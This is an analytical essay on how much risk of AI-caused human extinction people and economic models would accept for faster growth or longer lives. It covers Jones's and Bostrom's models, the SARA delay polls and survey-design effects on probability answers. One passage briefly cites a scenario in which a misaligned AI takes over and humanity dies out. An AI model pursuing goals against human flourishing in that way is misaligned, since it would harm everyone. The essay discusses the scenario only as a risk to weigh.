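With annual growth g at 10% and annual extinction risk δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility that requires ln c = 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The extinction risk over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Someone with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a roughly one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times richer.

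With γ at 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is 1.57. Growth of 57% takes four and a half years, over which the total risk is about 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. Since v is already above 5, society should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ.

Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the exercise is no guide to how much AI to build, but it does show how much the answer depends on preferences. A good argument against the logarithmic case is that it puts no ceiling on wellbeing, so an AI that could deliver infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and many economists work with a γ above 1.

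Tolerance for risk should also depend on how rich people already are. A person who consumes $10,000 a year and has the same γ of 2 would want to stop at the same level of consumption as the average American would, but would need about 18 years of AI growth to get there. By the same formula, that person should accept a total risk of about 17%. People in poorer countries would die in the same catastrophe, but a survey of Australians is a poor guide to the risk they would accept.

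### When AI lengthens life

Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts AI, followed by permanently faster growth and perhaps longer lives. When γ is 2, the total wellbeing of everyone, now and in the future, is proportional to

7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year, g is again the growth rate, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births. Jones sets r at 1%. Without AI, m is 1%, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and growth is 2%. The formula gives 350 − 25 = 325.

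If AI raises growth to 10% but does not improve health, the total rises only to 341.7. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the total is 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
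|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth hardly more risk than fast growth, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. That ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Jones says they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both are about how long people live.

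The same formula can be applied to SARA's offer. Suppose AI raises life expectancy by 20 years, from 100 to 120, and growth stays at 2%. The total is 355.7, and the highest acceptable risk is 8.6% when γ is 2 and 8.5% when it is 3. Solving climate change would raise the acceptable risk further. Both figures are well below the one in three that the 45-year-old would accept, because the model discounts later years and assumes everybody has a century of life to lose. They are still more than eight times the risk that half of Australians refused.

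Official valuations of safety also suggest that longer lives could justify more risk than faster growth could. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head and a lot for moderately faster growth to match. But 20 extra years at $250,000 each are worth $5 million, or fifty times as much. These valuations come mostly from choices about very small risks of individual deaths, so they are less reliable for a risk that could kill everyone at once.

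The Australians who refused may have been consistent. In Jones's model, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and lost years it causes. A person with a γ of 2 could consistently refuse a 1% risk for 20 more years of life if she thought extinction was at least nine times worse than those deaths and lost years. Jones admits that individuals in the model are indifferent between 10% of the population dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each of them has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the chance of losing everyone is worse, and a model that included this preference would have lower limits.

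In the model, greater concern for future generations can raise the acceptable risk, so it doesn't necessarily explain the refusals. If AI brings only wealth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption and a γ of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people would enjoy the longer lives too. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the population. A utilitarian who counts every year of life equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. Anyone who finds that morally unacceptable probably thinks humanity's survival matters in itself, beyond the number of years people live.

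Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare a future in which a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy with others in which a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human flourishing, takes over and humanity dies out immediately or later. With realistic risk aversion, a planner who could not eliminate the risk of extinction would often prefer never to build such an AI. As in Jones's models, this conclusion can reverse if wellbeing has no upper limit. Economic theory therefore gives no single correct tolerance for judging the public's answers, but it suggests that a consistent person should tolerate much more risk when AI offers longer life than when it offers only money. A survey could check whether people's answers follow that pattern.

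### Longevity against poverty in seven countries

A large experiment outside AI is a good model for measuring this kind of trade. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026) examines how many years in poverty people consider as bad as losing one year of life. The polling company YouGov surveyed nearly 20,000 people for the study in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

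Respondents imagined that they had caught a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them 1 to 40 more years, but paying for it would leave their household in poverty for the rest of their life. In another version, the drug would cost half the household's income. Both numbers of years varied at random, and each person answered three yes-or-no questions about each version.

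Suppose a woman has 10 years left and must choose between living them at her present standard of living and taking the drug, which would give her 20 years in poverty. If poverty destroys a share θ (theta) of the value of a year, the 20 poor years are worth 20 × (1 − θ) years at her present standard, and the drug is worth taking only if θ is below 0.5. If she refuses it, her θ is at least 0.5. In general, the dividing line is the years gained divided by all the years she would live with the drug. Decerf and colleagues could infer the distribution of θ across the population by plotting the share of people who took the drug at each dividing line, without knowing anyone's exact θ.

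The mean θ was 0.71 and the median was 0.95. National means ranged from 0.56 in Nigeria to 0.80 in Colombia. In the half-income version, which the researchers treat as giving a lower bound, the mean was 0.54. They conclude that people consider losing one year of life about as bad as spending one to two years in poverty.

The result is persuasive because the researchers tested it in several ways. They first offered the drug for free to check that people wanted it. They also looked for people who contradicted themselves, such as by refusing the drug when it added 20 years but accepting it when it added 10, and found that excluding them made little difference. In five countries, they showed about a third of respondents photographs of how poorer households live, in case people had trouble picturing it, and these respondents gave similar answers to the rest. They also had people explain their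 choices in 25 words or fewer. The samples were better educated than the national populations, but reweighting for education hardly changed the estimates.

AI researchers could copy nearly all of this except the omission of probabilities. Decerf and colleagues left them out on purpose, which made the questions easy because every respondent knew exactly how long they would live under each option. Health researchers use the term "time trade-off" for a choice between a shorter life in a good state and a longer life in a worse one. A question about AI catastrophe is closer to what they call a "standard gamble", in which a person can keep what they have or risk death for something better. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies* lists both among nine promising methods for medical decisions, but results from one don't transfer directly to the other.

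The poverty figures show that answers about giving up years of life can be a poor guide to the risk of death people would accept. If θ is 0.71, a life in poverty is worth 29% of a life out of it, so someone facing lifelong poverty should take any gamble that offers an escape and a less than 71% chance of death. Hardly anyone would do that. Most of the respondents were not poor and were imagining a fall into poverty, which may seem worse to them than poverty feels to people who have always lived with it. A certain loss of years may also feel quite different from a chance of dying tomorrow. Surveys about AI therefore have to ask directly about the probability of death.

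### Reasons to refuse the deal

People may say no because they don't believe the offer. One reader of the LessWrong post compared it to phoning Americans and asking whether they would like to save 50% on car insurance. Everyone would, the reader said, but most would assume a trick and hang up. Another reader knew people who could not say yes to any hypothetical they thought impossible. The author found some evidence of this resistance. Respondents' main worries about living forever were overpopulation and inequality, but telling them to assume both problems had been solved barely changed their answers.

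For doubt to explain a refusal at 1%, the 45-year-old with 40 years left would have to think there was only about a 2% chance that she would get the extra 20 years. If she thought the chance was 10%, the promise would be worth two years to her on average, and she should still accept a risk of up to 4.8%. Doubt that strong is possible when the promise concerns AI, but it would have to be very common to explain the answers of half the sample.

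Disbelief in the danger makes measured tolerance too high, just as disbelief in the benefits makes it too low. People who see no risk of extinction from AI, as most Australians in the Roy Morgan poll did, may accept a 1% risk in a questionnaire because the danger seems imaginary to them, and they may change their minds if they come to think it real. A survey should therefore ask people afterwards whether they took both the benefits and the danger seriously.

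Other people reject the idea of trading lives for gains. Decerf and colleagues quote the governor of New York, who said during the Covid-19 pandemic that "a human life is priceless, period!" They reply that if this were literally true, any material loss would be acceptable to save a life, and their respondents clearly did not think so about their own lives. They also suspect that much of the disgust comes from pricing life in money, so they measure both sides of the trade in years. A survey question about AI can also avoid money by offering cures instead of income.

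The moral objection to accepting extinction risk is harder to sustain when the benefit is a cure, because refusing a cure also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. An AI that halved the death rate would at first save about 30 million people a year. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so by a simple count the lives saved would exceed the expected deaths in under three years. An objector can answer that a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others, and that letting people die of disease is different from building the thing that kills them. Philosophers have debated that distinction for decades, and surveys of opinion won't resolve it.

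Pollsters can identify people who reject any extinction risk on principle by asking about a very small risk as well as a larger one. Someone who turns down a one-in-a-billion risk in exchange for a cure for every disease is almost certainly refusing on principle, or doesn't want the cure. Someone who accepts that risk but refuses a 1% risk is weighing the danger against the benefit. A survey that asks only about the 1% risk can't distinguish the two, because both refuse it. Researchers need to make this distinction before they decide how to count answers of zero in an average.

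The remaining group might take the gamble for themselves but feel they have no right to take it for anyone else. Medical questions avoid this difficulty because the patient who enjoys the benefit also bears the risk. Decerf and colleagues approached it by asking whether people in the respondent's country would choose to live 75 years in poverty or 50 years free of it. Two thirds said the shorter life, consistent with what people had said about themselves. But respondents were only predicting what others would choose, not making the choice for them.

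An argument for making this choice doesn't help a researcher interpret a "no" from someone who declines to make it. This applies even to what may be a good argument, that every vote on war or nuclear power also puts strangers at risk and that blocking AI would harm the sick.

An experiment with three groups could help separate people's reluctance to choose for others from their aversion to risking everyone at once. The first group would consider an operation for themselves, with a 1% chance of death and 20 more years of life if it works. The second would decide whether everyone in the world should have that operation, with a separate 1% risk for each person, so that about 80 million people would die and the rest would live longer. The third would decide whether to build an AI with the same benefit and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each individual's odds are identical in all three cases.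 A drop in acceptance between the first group and the second would reflect reluctance to choose for others. A further drop in the third would reflect both how much worse people think it is to risk losing everyone at once and how they feel about AI itself.

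## How long people would wait for safer AI

A survey that asks only whether people would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for 20 more years of life treats a refusal as a rejection of advanced AI altogether. Many people who fear AI would not go that far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, seem to favor building it after a very long delay. Some surveys therefore ask people to choose between AI now and safer AI later.

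Noetel reports that 80% of Australians surveyed for SARA would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI development if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority also supported 50-year delays, though Noetel does not give the exact share or the reduction in risk.

The 80% would wait at least ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, or more than two years for each percentage point. Their willingness to wait doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Someone could support the delay and still think 0.5% is far too high. (If the catastrophe is extinction, 0.5% is about 3,500 times what the aviation standard allows.) Someone else might accept 5% if there were no other way to get AI, but prefer to wait if they could.

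Some of the 80% might also support a delay that didn't make AI safer. The 75% of Americans who called building superintelligent AI a bad idea in the polls reported on LessWrong would presumably prefer a delay even if it didn't reduce the risk. Researchers could test this by offering part of the sample a 10-year delay that leaves the risk at 5%. If 60% of that group supported it, the promised safety would account for only 20 of the 80 percentage points of support.

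With a 50-year wait, the question again becomes a choice between AI and no AI for most adults. A 45-year-old who expects to live another 40 years would never see the technology, so she would get none of its benefits and face none of its risk.

### The break-even share

People die while they wait. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year or 620 million in ten years. If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting its probability by 4.5 points saves 4.5% of eight billion people, or 360 million expected lives. The delay costs only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. If AI would have prevented a share s of all deaths, the two sides balance when:

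s × 620 million = 360 million, so s = 58%

The 10-year delay therefore saves lives overall unless AI would have prevented more than 58% of all deaths. By comparison, a cure for every cancer would prevent only about one death in six.

At today's rate, 3.1 billion people would die during a 50-year delay, and the same cut in risk would save as many lives as the delay lost if AI could have prevented 12% of those deaths. A cure for cancer would be enough to make the delay lose more lives than it saved. The real threshold is probably lower, because the average person has about 40 years left. Most people alive today would die during the delay, which means more than four billion deaths and a break-even share below 9%.

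These calculations count some people twice, since a person killed by AI next year might have died of a heart attack during the delay anyway. They also leave out the 5% chance that early AI would save nobody. Correcting both lowers the break-even share from 58% to 56% for a ten-year delay, and from 12% to about 7.5% for a fifty-year delay.

How respondents understood "catastrophe" matters much more. If they had in mind an event that kills a tenth of humanity, the cut in risk would save only 36 million lives in expectation, and a 10-year delay would break even at 6%.

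Counting years of life instead of lives favors waiting. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, while most people who die in the next decade will be old. If AI prevented all of those 620 million deaths but gave each person only ten more years, it would add 6.2 billion years of life, compared with 14.4 billion saved by the lower risk of extinction. The case for hurrying therefore depends on AI being able to make old people young again, or at least keep them alive for decades.

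### Bostrom's argument for accepting the risk

Bostrom thinks AI may do that. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. His analysis is "person-affecting", meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97%, by the same reasoning as for the 45-year-old considering SARA's 1% offer.

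Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let p be the risk if AI launches today, g the proportion by which safety work cuts that risk each year, and t the number of years people wait:

- Risk at launch: P(t) = p × (1 − g)^t
- Expected years of life: E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before AI, which he sets at 1/40, and m1 is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The first part of E(t) is the time people can expect to live while waiting. The second part is their chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

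The best waiting times in Bostrom's model are mostly short. With a starting risk of 5%, it is best to launch immediately if safety improves by 10% a year, and to wait about seven months if it improves by 50% a year. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is 9.4 years. When Bostrom adds risk aversion, a preference for earlier benefits and a better quality of life after AI, the best delay for a 5% starting risk is still usually under a year. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up his preference for a short pause late in development, when researchers can test the actual system.

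The same formula can be applied to SARA's choice, in which waiting ten years cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, or by about 21% a year. Expected life is 1,330 years with an immediate launch and 1,094 with the wait, so the Australians who chose to wait would be giving up 18% of their life expectancy.

But the model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its annual death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. Bostrom gets the average remaining lifespan right but treats a child as being as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and a ten-year wait would take away less than 3% of their expected years, even if superintelligence did everything he assumes.

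The correction also changes the best waiting time. Another year of waiting is worthwhile, roughly, if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who will die in that year. At SARA's rate of progress, the risk falls by 1 percentage point in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.65 in the third. Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, so waiting is never worthwhile in his model. The actual rate is about 0.78%, which justifies waiting about two years, still much less than ten.

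The best time also depends on the person. Someone who cares only about her own survival should take SARA's ten-year delay if her chance of dying in that decade is below about 4.5%, which is true of most people under 50 in a rich country. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. Support for delay among older Australians would therefore help test whether people answer out of self-interest, though Bostrom adds that a grandparent may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake.

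### Future generations and doubtful cures

The most serious objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Deaths from old age during a delay do not threaten humanity's survival, but other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, do. If these carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity should keep waiting as long as AI risk falls by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. It does so in all ten years of SARA's delay, though only narrowly in the last. Caring about the future can still allow some AI risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs AI against such background dangers, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

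Bostrom's results change if people care even a little about later generations. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. In reply to similar criticisms, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a sensible view. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

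Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want and never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. SARA gives him some support, since four in five Australians would rather wait. But Australians are a small part of that population, and by Bostrom's reasoning they have less reason to hurry than most because they live unusually long.

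The promised cures may also reach fewer people than Bostrom assumes. Another reader of the forum version asked why everyone would live longer when the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If treatments reached only half of the people who would otherwise die, AI could not prevent 58% of deaths, and the 10-year delay would save lives overall.

If cures take five years to reach patients after advanced AI is launched, delaying the launch by ten years would still delay those cures by ten years. Medical progress during the delay is a stronger reason to wait, because it reduces the number of deaths that only advanced AI could prevent. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is without superintelligence.

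### What the delay questions leave out

Noetel's summary doesn't say whether rival companies and countries would wait too. A delay in one country might give a less careful rival the lead. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a rival launches during the ten years, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 3% from the rival plus 0.35% from the 70% chance that everyone waits, or 3.35%. That reduction from 5% is little more than a third of the one respondents were promised.

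A treaty is one way to make rivals wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available, which would also reduce what people lose during the delay. A respondent who expects to keep the AI tools she already uses gives up much less than one who thinks they would disappear, and SARA's respondents may have included both. They may also have overlooked the deaths that earlier AI could prevent. A pollster could mention those deaths to half of the sample and see how far support for waiting drops.

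Waiting may not reduce risk as much as promised. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. For example, work could move underground or into the military, or computing power could keep growing during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ends. In his model, if waiting brings no safety progress, it makes sense to launch immediately even at a 95% risk.

Safety might improve more slowly than the 21% a year implied by SARA's question. Most of Bostrom's later scenarios assume 5% or 10% a year before the most dangerous systems exist. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but they show how much the value of a ten-year delay depends on what researchers achieve in that time.

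| Yearly safety progress | Risk after ten years, starting from 5% | Expected lives saved | Break-even share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (SARA's offer) | 0.5% | 360 million | 58% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 260 million | 42% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 160 million | 26% |
| None | 5% | None | 0% |

If the risk fell by 10% a year, it would take 22 years to reach 0.5%, or 45 years if it fell by 5% a year. If progress is that slow, SARA's 50-year question is closer to the real choice than its 10-year question.

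## How number formats, reference points and wording change the answer

The risks in these trade-offs, such as 5% and 0.5%, are meaningful only if respondents can tell small probabilities apart. Many can't, and the clearest demonstration comes from a survey about expected risk, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its forecasting tournament. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post it wrote with Bridget Williams.

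In the first round, people answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers look much like those from the tournament, where the medians for extinction from any cause were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

The institute then asked the same group the same questions in a different format. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median answers were now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

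The estimate of extinction risk from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The original percentage for AI would mean about two million expected deaths a year, nearly 14,000 times as many as from aviation. The later estimate would mean three or four a year, about 44 times fewer than from aviation.

### Was it the format or the examples?

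The experiment can't separate the effect of the number format from the effect of the examples, because the institute changed both at once. It would have needed four groups: percentages with and without examples, and 1 in X with and without examples. Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some people may have taken the second round as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. The median answers were a little smaller than 1 in 10 million, as if people had looked for a very rare event on the list and decided that extinction was rarer still. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later round without the rarest examples, in which several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He doesn't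 say how many did so or how far the median moved.

The number format probably contributed too. People see percentages in election forecasts and exam results, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and they see odds of 1 in several million mainly in lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

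The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from 40% in the first round to 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large the risks are. Surveys of this kind are therefore more reliable for comparing risks than for measuring them.

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second method on superforecasters or experts. They may be harder to sway, since many had settled views or long practice with probabilities. But despite their expertise, AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave different answers to logically equivalent questions about when AI would reach various milestones.

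### Which answer is closer to the truth?

Karger thinks examples probably help, because most people have no feel for events much rarer than those in their daily lives. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. A single guess is weak evidence, and the example raised this estimate, whereas the examples in the survey greatly lowered estimates.

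There is a good reason to doubt the lower estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the risk. The total is 31 times the original estimate. Few respondents can have had an argument strong enough to support 1 in 30 million, so as a forecast it is almost certainly overconfident. This objection doesn't rule out any estimate from 0.01% to 10%, so it doesn't show that 2% is right.

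The objection applies only to forecasts. A person who says she would accept at most a 1 in 30 million risk is stating a preference, which she can hold without knowing anything about AI.

### Small numbers that feel the same

Some people struggle with the arithmetic of risk. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) gave a short test to well-educated American adults, and between 16% and 20% got the easiest questions wrong, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the biggest risk. About four in five could not convert a 1 in 1,000 chance into a percentage. If a respondent whose limit is 1 in 1,000 enters it as 1%, the researcher records a tolerance ten times too high.

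People who can do the conversion may still not know whether the result is large or small. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told separate groups that a chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone living nearby. The groups rated the plant about equally risky. People told the risks apart only when the researchers also gave them fairly detailed scenarios for comparison, each with its own probability, so that they could draw on their own sense of danger.

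Some trade-off surveys show each respondent one randomly chosen probability, which leaves them nothing to compare it with. Suppose 55% accept the deal at 1 in 100,000 and 55% also accept it at 1 in 10 million. A researcher might conclude that people don't mind a hundredfold increase in risk, when respondents didn't know whether the number they saw was high or low. Showing each person a series of rising probabilities makes the difference visible, but people may then respond to a probability's place in the series more than to its size.

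Carelessly chosen comparisons can also mislead. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism (for 1970 to 2007), 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. The lifetime risk of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000. The annual flood risk looks about 27 times smaller than that, but over 80 years it adds up to about 1 in 100,000, three times the lightning risk.

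### Percentages and 1 in X

The same probability can feel riskier in one format than in another. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see an event as less risky when it is described as a "5% chance" than as something "1 in 20 people" will experience. Half of SARA's respondents refused a 1% risk, and that share might have been higher if the researchers had written "1 in 100".

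Psychologists also use "1-in-X effect" for a difference in perceived risk between two ways of writing the same frequency. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a medical risk to be higher when they read it as 1 in 200 than as 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with larger samples and confirmed the effect, but found it smaller than the original studies had suggested. Other research has found the opposite. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, when two frequencies are equal, people see the one with the smaller first number as less risky, apparently because they pay more attention to the number of victims than to the size of the group.

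The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave much lower estimates in the 1 in X format. This is consistent with the format making risks feel larger, because respondents were choosing a number to match a feeling. If 1 in 1,000 feels like a lot and 0.1% feels like almost nothing, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has to write a much bigger X to say so. The same thing could happen when people state the highest risk they would accept. The format would then make people reject more of the risks a researcher offers and set stricter limits of their own, and both would lower measured tolerance.

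These effects are far too small to explain a factor of 750,000. In the medical studies, people's ratings moved by a fraction of the scale. The examples, alone or combined with an open box for X, must account for most of the change.

### The extra value of zero

People will often pay far more to eliminate a risk than for an equal reduction that leaves some risk. In a study by Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), parents considered an insecticide that caused two kinds of injury, inhalation poisoning and child poisoning, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. They would pay an extra $2.38 a bottle to reduce both rates to 5, and $8.09 to reduce them to zero. Each one-point reduction in both rates was therefore worth about 24 cents a bottle between 15 and 5, and about $1.14 between 5 and zero.

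Psychologists call this preference for eliminating a risk entirely zero-risk bias. It is clearer in a study by Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), where eliminating one risk meant preventing fewer cases of cancer overall. They asked a group that included judges, legislators and company executives about two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans would each prevent six cases across both sites. A third would prevent only five but eliminate all four at the second site, and 42% of the respondents ranked it above at least one of the other two.

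Paying more to eliminate a risk entirely can be reasonable. For example, a parent who knows that a product is harmless can stop locking it away. But the third clean-up plan offers no such convenience, because the other site still causes cancer.

SARA's delay question avoided this problem by asking about a fall in risk from 5% to 0.5%. A fall from 4.5% to zero would have been the same size, but more people would probably have agreed to wait for it. A question about waiting for "safe AI" has the same problem, since some respondents will take "safe" to mean no risk at all.

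### How many deaths?

Researchers have also found that people's answers often change little with the size of the harm. In the best-known example, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have pictured a single bird covered in oil and based their offers on how much that image upset them.

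A tolerance survey could have the same problem. Someone who wanted to cap expected deaths would set a limit ten times stricter for an AI that might kill eight billion people than for one that might kill 800 million. If two groups each considered one of these disasters and gave the same limit, researchers would struggle to tell whether people thought the disasters equally bad or had just pictured "a terrible disaster" in either case.

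Even people who do count deaths may not give extinction any special weight. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with samples totalling 2,507 people. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The main studies asked people to rank three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

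Anyone who counts deaths will choose the first difference, because it is 6.4 billion lives out of eight billion, compared with 1.6 billion for the second. The second difference, between an 80% loss and extinction, will be the choice of people who care more about losing humanity's future, since survivors of an 80% loss can rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Only about one in five participants chose it in the basic version.

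| Version of the question | UK sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Victims can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The other versions help to explain why. When the victims were zebras, or when nobody died, more people chose the second difference, which suggests that in the basic version the immediate deaths had taken up most of their attention. A short reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived roughly doubled the share. Among Oxford students, the promise of a wonderful future raised it from 37% to 77%. (For the British sterilisation version the increase was clear, but in the US it was small enough that chance could explain it.)

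If the difference between losing 80% of humanity and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%, then extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80%. Someone who believes this should, to be consistent, accept less than half as much risk of extinction as of an 80% loss. Someone who only counts deaths should accept 80% as much. Adding one sentence about the future could therefore lower many people's limits for extinction while hardly affecting their limits for lesser catastrophes.

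The answers people gave after the reminder are worth taking seriously, even though it could be seen as making the question leading. The reminder supplied no controversial facts, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad whichever version they saw. But a researcher who adds such a reminder should also remind people what they would lose by refusing the AI. Otherwise respondents read about the long-term losses from one choice and only the short-term losses from the other.

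### Sliders, bands and words

A response scale can hide the differences a researcher wants to measure. In October 2023, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* surveyed 396 American voters and 118 AI experts, who rated the likelihood of 18 harms, from loss of privacy to extinction, on a slider that moved in 1% steps.

Someone who thought AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction had to set the slider to either 0%, which meant impossible, or 1%, which was 100 times too high. If 40 of 100 such people had chosen 1% and the rest 0%, their average would have been 0.4%, or 40 times what they each believed. Because the slider also started at zero, a zero could come from someone who was certain AI would not cause extinction, someone who thought the chance was tiny, or someone who never touched the slider.

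The survey measured the seriousness of each harm on a second slider, which ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A voter who rated a financial meltdown as catastrophic could not give extinction a higher score. The median voter also spent only 10.3 minutes on 38 questions about AI and a page or more of personal details, or at most 16 seconds per AI question. The scale and the fast pace do little harm when ranking 18 risks, which was a large part of the study's purpose, but they would ruin a question about tolerance.

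People may judge a risk differently in words than in numbers. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the risk of extinction as a percentage in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the median answer was 15%, the mean was 26% and the most common answer was about 1%. Only 13% of people said exactly zero, although 66% had called extinction "not at all likely" in the group's survey a few weeks earlier. If 66% of people would say "not at all likely" and half would give a number of 15% or higher, at least 16% would give both answers, unless opinion changed in those few weeks or the questions covered different periods.

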